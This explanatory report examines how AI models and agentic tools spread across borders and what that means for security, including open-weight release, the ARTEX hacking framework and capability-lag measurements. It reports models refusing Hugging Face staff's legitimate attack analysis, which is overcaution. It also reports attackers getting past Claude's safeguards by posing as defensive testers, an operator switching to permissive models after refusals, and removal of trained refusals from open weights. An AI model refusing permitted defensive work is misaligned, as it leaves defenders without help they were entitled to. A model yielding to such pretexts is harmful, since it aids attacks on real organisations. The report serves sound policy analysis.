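# The spread of AI tools across borders and its effects on international security

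## How AI models and tools cross borders

On 26 July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. ARTEX is a free program that uses AI to probe computer networks for weaknesses. About three months later, a China-linked espionage group used it for 11 days against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike, cited in Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

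AI models and the tools built on them now reach users in almost every country soon after release. Most users want help with ordinary work such as writing, programming or translation. Some want to break into computers, and governments worry that others will want help with weapons. Whether this spread endangers international security, and whether it calls for international rules, depends first on what crosses a border and who controls it afterwards.

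### Models, weights and the software around them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, which Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes as essentially the model's knowledge. Producing the weights takes data, skilled staff and a great deal of computing power. The result is a set of files, and anyone who has those files and enough hardware can run the model.

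An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Companies often call open-weight models "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that this overstates how much the public gets, because many releases leave out the training data and code that outsiders would need to rebuild the model from scratch. The weights matter most for security because they are enough to run a model and repurpose it.

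When someone downloads an AI model, the only safeguard against misuse that comes with it is its trained tendency to refuse certain requests, which is part of its weights. Filters on what users send and receive, staff who look for patterns of abuse, and the power to ban accounts all belong to the service around the model.

An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as able to create files, act on the web or hand tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. An agent framework provides the software that agents need, connecting a model to tools and dividing a task among several agents. The hacking framework ARTEX includes a command shell, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that breaks the job into pieces, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking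 framework spreads to another China-linked group*. ARTEX doesn't contain a model, so operators plug in an American or Chinese one, as Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) explains. A single operation can therefore combine a framework from one country with a model from another and attack targets in a dozen more.

### The routes, and who keeps control

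The simplest route is for a user to download a model's weights from a public repository. From then on, the developer cannot see who runs the model or for what, and a correction reaches only the users who choose to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. People who hold the weights can remove the safeguards trained into them, and nobody can recall the copies already made.

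This leaves the developer with decisions to make before release and a few weak tools afterwards. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of caution. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more users got access through an API, and the full weights were released last. After release, a developer can search public sites for modified versions or try to trace them through identifying marks embedded in the model, though such marks are harder to maintain in open weights than in a closed service. Licences restrict only users who comply with them, and Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence terms forbade it.

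The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who can run them in practice. Many users will instead rent such a model from a hosting company. The host can monitor its customers and cut them off, much as the developer of a closed model can, but it can't control what they do after they move to another host.

When people use a closed model remotely, they send questions and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can log requests, limit their number, close accounts, change the model for every user at once or stop serving a country altogether, but it often uses these powers late. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model against about 30 targets around the world. The group had got past the model's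 safeguards by posing as a security firm running defensive tests, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a memorandum by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Anthropic could end the group's access only after the attack had begun. It could also learn from the attack, and has since sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity, from cases that include this campaign, by attack technique.

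A supplier's control also stops at its own service. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Check Point examined ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left their databases exposed. They saw safeguards respond only where an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. This is one operator in a small and accidental sample, but here one company's refusal led a user to switch models rather than stop.

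Distillation means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a strong "teacher" model, which transfers part of the teacher's capability. Someone puts many questions to the teacher, collects the answers and trains the student on them. The developer of a closed teacher may notice the unusual traffic and close the accounts during collection, but the developer of an open-weight teacher has no such chance. In either case the student has its own weights, so whoever trained it controls it and can keep it private, sell access to it, or publish it for others to download.

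Stealing a model gives the thief an exact copy. The developer keeps its own copy and may not know that another exists, and it cannot monitor or update the stolen one. The public evidence is more about attacks on the industry than about stolen models. CrowdStrike (2026) attributes more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies between April 2025 and March 2026 to groups linked to China, and interprets them as an effort to acquire AI capabilities that China cannot build fast enough. The figure covers technology companies of every sort, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions. An intrusion into a technology company also does not mean that the attackers copied a frontier model's weights.

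AI methods cross borders through published research. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that researchers usually share them openly. Export controls, the laws that require a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge may leave a country, generally exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, as Brockmann explains for SIPRI. Once people have read a paper, its author cannot take back what they learned. But a laboratory that learns a training method from a paper still has to find the data, chips and staff to use it, which is slower and more expensive than downloading a trained model.

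Some tools, such as ARTEX, are built on top of models. ARTEX's developer closed the project in October 2026 because of the misuse. By then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 forks, copies that anyone can develop further, and rebranded versions were in circulation, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). A tool's author can stop updating it and a code-sharing site can take down its page, but neither step removes the copies on other people's machines. Any remaining control depends on the model behind the tool. If an operator relies on a closed model, its supplier may notice the misuse and refuse service. An operator who runs an open-weight model on his own computers has no such supplier, so outsiders have to detect the attack at the target.

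### What openness gives

A ministry or hospital that builds its work on a closed foreign model depends on the supplier's prices and decisions about which versions to keep running, and on the politics of the country where the supplier operates. Downloaded weights keep working whatever the original developer decides. This permanence is a considerable advantage for countries with no frontier developer of their own, but it also worries security officials because it makes misuse hard to stop.

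An organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records or legal files to another company, and it can work where internet connections are poor. A developer who starts from published weights avoids the expense of training a model from scratch, though running a large one still costs money. Tse and colleagues add that users can adapt open weights to languages and professions that commercial suppliers neglect, and that defenders can run them on their own infrastructure to look for vulnerabilities and respond to incidents.

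Research may be the strongest argument for releasing model weights openly. Interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, sometimes requires direct access to the weights, which an ordinary API does not give. With the weights, outside auditors can also check a developer's claims against the model itself and repeat one another's experiments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts safety research and the decentralising of power among the benefits of advanced open-weight models, which it places only several months behind the best closed models.

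The size of these benefits is less certain than their existence. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight AI and argued by analogy, citing, for instance, an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run. That estimate may or may not apply to open-weight models, which differ from ordinary software in cost and transparency. Z.AI also has a commercial interest in the practice its staff describe. The claims about privacy and research are more certain, because they follow from having the model files and do not depend on an economic forecast.

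### Diffusion, proliferation and the comparison with weapons

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new users and countries, whatever their purpose. Proliferation is the spread of weapons, or of the means to make them, to actors who lacked them. A clinic that downloads a model to translate leaflets for its patients is an example of diffusion, not proliferation. Calling every such download proliferation assumes that the model gives its holder a new means of making weapons, which is the point in dispute. Whether it does can depend on the holder. A trained weapons scientist may gain nothing from the model, while a novice may gain something, or may still lack the materials and practical skill.

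The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, which writers on AI policy often make, fails in several respects. Each kilogram of fissile material has to be produced in an industrial plant, whereas copying a model takes only storage and transfer time. Because copying leaves the original weights in place, it doesn't create a gap in anyone's inventory as stealing uranium does. Models are almost always transferred electronically, which makes the transfers much less visible to export-control authorities than shipments of goods. Brockmann notes that enforcement has to rely on methods such as audits with digital forensics. Both technologies have civilian uses, but fissile material is used in reactors, under inspection and in a limited number of places, while millions of people use at work the same model file that might help an attacker.

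AI models are in some ways less alarming than nuclear weapons. A model supplies advice or acts through a computer, so a person using it to cause harm still needs equipment, materials or a vulnerable target, while a warhead is destructive by itself. Frontier models also depend on specialised chips, which are physical objects that governments can count, at least in principle. The nuclear comparison is a poor guide to both control and harm, because most controls that work for uranium do not suit model weights, and an additional copy of a model does far less harm than an additional bomb.

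### Four claims to test

Arguments about the spread of AI tend to conflate several claims that could each be true or false independently. One is that the spread of AI lowers the barriers to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. This claim depends on uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's success at a task compared with the other means they have, such as textbooks and search engines. A model may answer dangerous questions well but give little uplift to someone whose main obstacle is laboratory work.

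Another claim is that AI tools aid cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals, telecommunications and finance. ARTEX is evidence that attackers adopt AI tools quickly, but stealing mail from a ministry is different from shutting down a power grid. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses.

The spread of AI may also unsettle relations between states. This could happen if a government blames the wrong country for an attack, if leaders rely on AI advice in a crisis, or if one country depends on another's models. None of these requires a new weapon or a successful attack on a power station.

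The claim that all this calls for rules above the national level needs a separate argument. Better defences at home might contain even grave dangers. Or the tools might already have spread too far for any agreement to limit them, which would give states more reason to cooperate on detection and response than on restricting access. The case for international rules is strongest where one country's lax controls expose all the others and those others cannot protect themselves alone.

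Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Theory can identify the conditions under which wide access to a technology becomes dangerous, but it cannot establish whether those conditions hold. Download counts and similar measures show how fast AI capabilities spread, but not what people do with them. Trials that compare people with and without AI come closest to measuring uplift, but researchers stop them well short of having participants build a weapon.

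Tests of models show what a system can do under set conditions. Bengio and colleagues warn that results on standard tests do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that models now more often distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. Case reports prove that something has happened at least once. They come mostly from companies that sell AI or security, and they omit undetected attacks, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common such attacks are. Simulated crises show how models or human players behave in a conflict without real stakes. Forecasts record what informed people expect and how much they disagree. The history of national and international controls shows what governments and companies tried and whether the technology spread anyway, but it seldom shows how far the technology would have spread without those efforts.

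## Theories of what happens when more people can use a dangerous technology

Wider access to a dangerous technology does not necessarily lead to more harm. The people who gain access may not want to hurt anyone, may fail when they try, or may face defences that the same technology has improved. Theorists disagree about how much these factors limit the danger. They argue mostly from simplified models and historical analogies, but each argument depends on a few premises that evidence could confirm or refute.

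### Cheaper training and a moving frontier

AI capabilities would spread even if no developer published its weights, because training a model to a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer spends a sum *i* on computing power for training. Hardware prices determine how many operations *b* the money buys, so *b* = *h*(*i*). The quality of the training algorithms determines the performance *p* those operations yield, so *p* = *a*(*b*) = *a*(*h*(*i*)). Chips and algorithms both improve over time, so the same money buys more performance every year.

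Falling training costs have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model over time, which benefits the largest spenders too. If a dangerous capability appears once models pass a certain level of performance, the company with the biggest budget reaches it first, followed by a firm with a moderate budget and eventually an individual. By then the company has a better model. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will first be available to a few developers and then spread, while the leaders keep an advantage they could use for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models.

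The conclusion assumes, for simplicity, that every actor's spending stays constant, that all benefit equally from better methods, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. In practice, companies raised their spending thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021 and now keep many of their methods secret, which widens the leaders' advantage. But a small actor who downloads published weights, or steals unpublished ones, does not have to wait for training to become cheaper. The leaders' advantage also shrinks on tasks where performance has an upper limit. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program would be of almost no extra use.

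Some dangerous capabilities may first appear in small models rather than at the frontier. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the compute of the language model GPT-3, and other specialised biological models may need just as little. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, worries that regulators who watch only the largest training runs would miss such models. He cites a projection that the cost of training to a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, though he warns that progress may hit unknown limits. Of the two predictions, the access effect seems more likely to hold. The performance effect protects people only if someone turns the leaders' better models into working defences.

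### When attackers and defenders both improve

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that it can change simply because both sides invest more, even if neither increases its investment faster than the other. Other writers often treat the balance as a fixed property of a weapon or an era.

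Their main example is the zero-day, a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix it do not. Let a system contain *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*, each searching at random. While neither side has found everything, the expected number of zero-days is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*,

which is the number the attackers find multiplied by the share the defenders have missed. Take a system with ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attackers can expect 1.6 zero-days. If each finds five, they can expect 2.5, so better tools on both sides have helped the attackers. At eight each the figure is back to 1.6, and at ten each it is zero, because the defenders have run out of flaws to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find it in ground invasions too, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large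 enough one can hold the whole front.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing investment by both sides to favour attackers at first and defenders later when four conditions are met: thin defences leave gaps, a fully defended point withstands attack, defenders can eventually cover every point, and the attack's success depends on breaking through somewhere. The pattern could also arise without these conditions. Missile defence probably does not follow it, because defenders are unlikely ever to cover every path a missile could take. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, then on average five missiles out of ten get through, and fifty out of a hundred. More investment by both sides then keeps helping the attacker.

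The argument about AI and hacking is that AI helps both sides find more flaws, the number of flaws is finite, and defenders fix what they find, so AI should favour attackers at first and defenders later. The last two premises are weak. Programmers keep adding new flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive defensive advantage only if defenders find most flaws faster than new ones arrive. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result also assumes organisations will invest in defence. If attackers in the ten-flaw example improve from two discoveries to eight while defenders stay at two, the expected number of zero-days rises from 1.6 to 6.4. However, automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders even early on.

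None of this applies easily to biology. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks for later work. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein predictor could readily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. Bengio and colleagues cite a single study suggesting that attackers already have an advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

Some writers think the question of whether a technology favours attack or defence is badly framed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that "offence-defence balance" can refer to the incentive to attack, the amount of damage or the difficulty of the work, and argues that policy should push towards defence whichever side is ahead. That is sensible advice for someone choosing which tools to fund, but less useful to someone deciding whether to restrict a particular model, who needs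 to know which side the model would help more. History doesn't settle this either. War deaths over the centuries show no obvious long-run trend, which some take as a sign that the balance is stable, but *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance.

### When a single success is enough

In a 2019 article, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the worst case. His argument can be put in four steps:

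1. People will go on inventing things, and nobody can tell beforehand which inventions will make mass destruction cheap and easy.
2. Among the many people able to use such an invention, a few would want to.
3. Police forces cannot reliably stop every such person in advance, and no global authority can make every country try.
4. So if invention continues for long enough, it will probably produce something that devastates civilisation, unless the conditions in step 3 change.

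Bostrom asks the reader to imagine that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear explosion from ordinary materials. In reality, fissile material is hard to produce, which has limited how many people could build a bomb. Kembery similarly argues that if nuclear weapons had been easier to make, they would have been far harder to contain by methods compatible with present ethical values. Bostrom discusses two remedies, much stronger preventive policing and effective global governance, both of which could do great harm in the wrong hands.

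Bostrom's hypothesis applies only if someone invents a technology that makes destruction easy for almost anyone who has it, and it leaves open whether AI, or anything else yet invented, is such a technology. AI advice alone does not remove the physical obstacles to an attack. Pilz and colleagues observe that controls on laboratory equipment and screening of synthetic DNA orders could stop an attacker even when the knowledge is widely available. Bostrom's argument still gives a reason to watch whether those obstacles are disappearing, because a single engineered pandemic, unlike even a large number of thefts, could destroy a society.

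### Access and the ability to use it

Bostrom spends little time on the step from having a technology to using it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined that step in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which sets out adoption-capacity theory. He argued that adopting a military innovation takes money and organisational change. Armed forces and other groups differ greatly in how much of each they can manage, so an innovation may spread slowly and unevenly even after everyone knows about it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and force a navy to reorganise. Suicide bombing costs little, yet some long-established armed groups never took it up because it didn't fit the way they worked.

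AI models considerably lower the financial barrier but don't remove it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run them. The paper also draws a lesson from the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones gave the weaker side reconnaissance and precision strikes it could not otherwise have afforded. That advantage wore off once both sides had drones, and cheap attacks began to force expensive countermeasures.

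Horowitz's organisational barrier is harder to apply to AI, because software may do some of the organising, as ARTEX's planner does. Adoption-capacity theory is therefore more reassuring about weapons that need laboratories, suppliers and people with hands-on experience than about attacks carried out entirely on computers.

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and co-authors argued that the risk of an open model has to be measured against its substitutes. A would-be attacker already has search engines, textbooks, ordinary software and other AI models. The marginal risk of releasing a model is the additional harm an attacker could do with it, beyond what those substitutes already allow. On this view, a model's ability to answer a dangerous question is not sufficient reason to restrict it. Uplift is the same comparison applied to one person and one task.

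*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's contrast between software and armies. Swire argued that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who learn of them can fix them. An army that publishes the location of its land mines, however, learns little from outsiders in return. Whether disclosure is dangerous thus depends on whether attackers would have found out anyway and whether defenders can act on what they learn.

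Comparing a model with its substitutes seems right, but the comparison is easy to misuse. The added risk varies with the user, since a model may add nothing for a virologist and something for a student. The baseline also changes with each release. Suppose each of ten releases raises a novice's chance of success by one percentage point over the release before. An assessor who compares each model only with its predecessor will find a small marginal risk every time, even though the novice's chance will have risen by ten points in total. A fair assessment should compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor.

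### Time to prepare

Even if dangerous capabilities eventually spread, the delay before they do may be useful. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that advanced AI could make very harmful attacks easier, that some people would attempt them, and that present defences are inadequate. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must stop the spread indefinitely by tracking chips, restricting access to model weights and building safeguards into models.

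Toner argues that a government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few organisations able to afford the largest training runs, but that keeping a particular ability from terrorists is much harder because the cost of that ability falls every year. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in anyone's garden soil. Controls would grow more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that the real nuclear regime was enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

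Toner would concentrate on the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time defenders know roughly what is coming. Operators of power grids could rework their security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and screen DNA orders. She offers these as illustrations and says she is no expert in either field. Forecasting a capability earlier or delaying its general release would lengthen the buffer, so she supports limited restrictions that give defenders more time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar proposal in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that limiting diffusion blocks good uses along with bad ones and becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and they urged governments to also reduce the harm expected from whatever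 diffusion occurs.

The buffer may be too short for the work that has to be done in it. Toner writes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A software company may issue a fix within that time. Replacing old control systems in thousands of waterworks is likely to take longer, as is building the capacity to make a new vaccine quickly, and some countries will be much slower than others. Toner admits that the buffer may prove too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation better at hacking. Defenders would then have no warning. Developers may also fail to notice a dangerous ability before they release a model.

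Her argument is stronger against permanent restriction than against restriction in general. If six more months would let hospitals install a defence, a six-month delay is worthwhile even though the capability will eventually spread. Where no adequate defence is in prospect, there is little to do except prolong the buffer. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways to restrict capabilities that heavily favour attackers.

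### Withholding a model when rivals release theirs

Delay can do harm if the wrong people have to wait. Commey studies a laboratory that already has an AI model useful to both attackers and defenders, in a world where others may publish something comparable. His welfare model adds up benefits and harms over time, giving less weight to later ones, and compares four policies: keeping the model under controlled access, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publishing them at once with safeguards, and publishing them at once with hardly any.

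The main variables are how quickly different groups find an adequate substitute for the withheld model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal a model, distil one or use a foreign release. They find a substitute at a rate λ<sub>S</sub>, and ordinary defenders find one at a rate λ<sub>D</sub>. Commey assumes constant rates, so the average wait is one divided by the rate. His illustrative values of 0.95 and 0.70 a year give adversaries an average wait of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43 years. Opportunistic attackers, who have few other sources, form a separate group. The other inputs are how useful the model is to each group, how quickly defenders put it to work, the ordinary benefits of openness, and the harm from being unable to recall published weights.

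Under these assumptions, if a group obtains substitutes for the model at rate λ, the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Withholding the model gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when the adversaries' rate, λ<sub>S</sub>, is greater than the defenders' rate, λ<sub>D</sub>. With the illustrative rates, 39 per cent of sophisticated adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would still lack a substitute after a year, so publishing the model would help defenders more than sophisticated adversaries if it is equally useful to both. It would also give opportunistic attackers nearly the whole capability, so Commey does not conclude that release is always better.

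He then ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8 per cent. These figures are shares of the combinations he chose and don't measure how probable each outcome is. Controlled access came out best in 32.3 per cent of cases when he widened the ranges of the inputs and in 7.7 per cent when he narrowed them.

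The case for release assumes that adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey shows that if adversaries instead find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries in the first year. The ranking of the policies also depends heavily on how much opportunistic misuse there is. Controlled access ranks first in 2.5 per cent of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and in 38.2 per cent in the highest. Commey identifies the assumption that more open policies bring greater ordinary benefits as the most consequential structural assumption.

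Commey also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently of the others. This fits the problem badly, because when a rival laboratory publishes the weights of a strong model, everyone can download them on the same day. The gap between adversaries and defenders then depends less on who can obtain a model and more on who can put it to use.

The same mathematics limits how much Toner's buffer can help. If defenders need two years on average to deploy a protection and adversaries need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. Extending it indefinitely would not raise the chance above one in nine, because adversaries usually find a substitute before defenders deploy the protection. Deploying protections faster would help more than prolonging the embargo.

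Nobody has measured the quantities that would settle the question, including how long adversaries and defenders take to find a substitute and how often a supplier's safeguards obstruct legitimate defence. Commey gives one example of safeguards delaying defenders, though a single case can't establish how often this happens. After an intrusion in July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked commercial models to analyse the attack. The models refused because the evidence contained real attack code, so the staff completed the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines.

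### A worked example with invented numbers

The disagreements above can be placed in a simple formula:

expected successful attacks = actors with access × share who try × chance of success.

Every number in the following table is invented. The table begins with 10,000 people who have access to some tool in a given year. One in a thousand of them attempts an attack, and one attempt in ten succeeds.

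| Situation | Actors with access | Share who try | Chance of success | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 1 |
| Tenfold access, nothing else changes | 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 10 |
| Tenfold access, defences halve the chance of success | 100,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 5 |
| Tenfold access, defences cut the chance to a tenth | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 1 |
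| Tenfold access, newcomers less inclined to attack, defences halve the chance | 100,000 | 0.02% | 5% | 1 |
| Tenfold access, a better tool doubles the chance | 100,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |

The number of successful attacks is the number of people with access, multiplied by the share who try and by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If access rises tenfold, the product of the other two terms must fall tenfold to cancel the increase. If defences only halve the chance of success and the share who try stays the same, there will be five times as many successful attacks as before. The share who try may fall as access widens, because the first people to obtain a hacking tool may include many who went looking for one, while later users are more likely to be students and office staff. It could also rise, if news of easy successes tempts people who would otherwise not have bothered.

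The formula measures the number of attacks but not their size. That is tolerable for fraud, where losses add up, but not for the catastrophes that concern Bostrom. Assuming that attacks are independent, if the expected number capable of killing millions rose from 0.01 to 0.1 a year, the annual chance of at least one would rise from about 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. Few governments would accept that risk, even though the expected number would still be below one.

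Researchers can measure some of the three terms much better than others. Download counts, prices and the lag between closed and open models give a fair idea of how many actors could obtain a capability, although some of those actors could never run it. Trials with novices and tests of AI models provide evidence about parts of the chance of success. The share who try is the hardest to estimate, because case reports give at best a minimum count of attempts and almost nobody knows how many people had the same tool and did nothing harmful with it.

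## Measurements of how fast and how widely AI models spread

The capability lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a level of performance and the first open-weight model to do so. It is the closest available measure of Toner's adaptation buffer. Recent estimates mostly fall between three and seven months. They differ partly because open-weight models are closer to the frontier in some subjects than in others and because researchers measure the lag differently.

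### How to compute a lag

Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 is a convenient example because two governments have tested it. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) compared it with closed models on hacking tasks. The method in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes down to four steps:

1. Choose the tasks. AISI used 70 short exercises, from 18 that a technically trained person with little security experience could typically solve to 8 that call for ten years' experience or more.
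2. Run every model under the same conditions. Each got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.
3. Find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the match held at all four levels of difficulty.
4. Subtract the release dates. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag is 131 days, or a little over four months.

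AISI measured a longer lag when it tested whether the models could carry out a long attack from start to finish in a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic on 24 November 2025, for a lag of 204 days. Together, the two results give AISI's published range of four to seven months. AISI had earlier found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

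The range fits the best open-weight model better than the runner-up, DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag there must therefore be more than seven months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer such tests, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may have lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

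The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, as AISI had found. On a wider set of tests that included mathematics, science and programming, it was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind in hacking and six months behind on the wider tests.

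### Why the estimates differ

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI put the average lag in general capability at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch redraws the benchmark results at random many times and recalculates the index each time. An open-weight model counts as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the redraws. This rule is generous, because a model that is very probably worse than its rival can still count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the average lag for 2026 rose from four months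 to six.

Under the stricter rule, the lag is longer than four months for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). On central scores, it was therefore at least five months behind at release. A rough estimate from the average gap is similar. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points in early 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about seven months of progress. Four months is better read as the shortest plausible lag than as the typical one.

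The two institutes also measure the lag at different times. AISI compared release dates, so it measured the lag at its shortest, on the day a strong open-weight model comes out. The lag then grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model is released, and Epoch's average includes that period. The lag also depends on which model is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

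Epoch built a separate index for hacking from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The best open-weight model on the index in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry puts the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | Subject | How the months are counted | Lag |
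|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | Daily average, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Daily average, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | Release dates, GLM-5.2 only | About 6 months |
| AISI, models of 2025 | Hacking | Release dates | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, models of 2026 | Hacking | Release dates | 4 to 7 months |
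| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | Index score, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these figures probably understate the gap, because they rely on public benchmarks. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that explanation. GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, compared with 81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 42 on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5. The tests differ in content as well as secrecy, so tuning may not account for the whole difference. Still, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below Opus 4.6 on the private test, although Z.ai had placed it between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding.

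An open-weight model can even rank first on a single public benchmark. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the model's developer, Z.ai, ran that comparison itself, and the model is half a year behind on Epoch's index.

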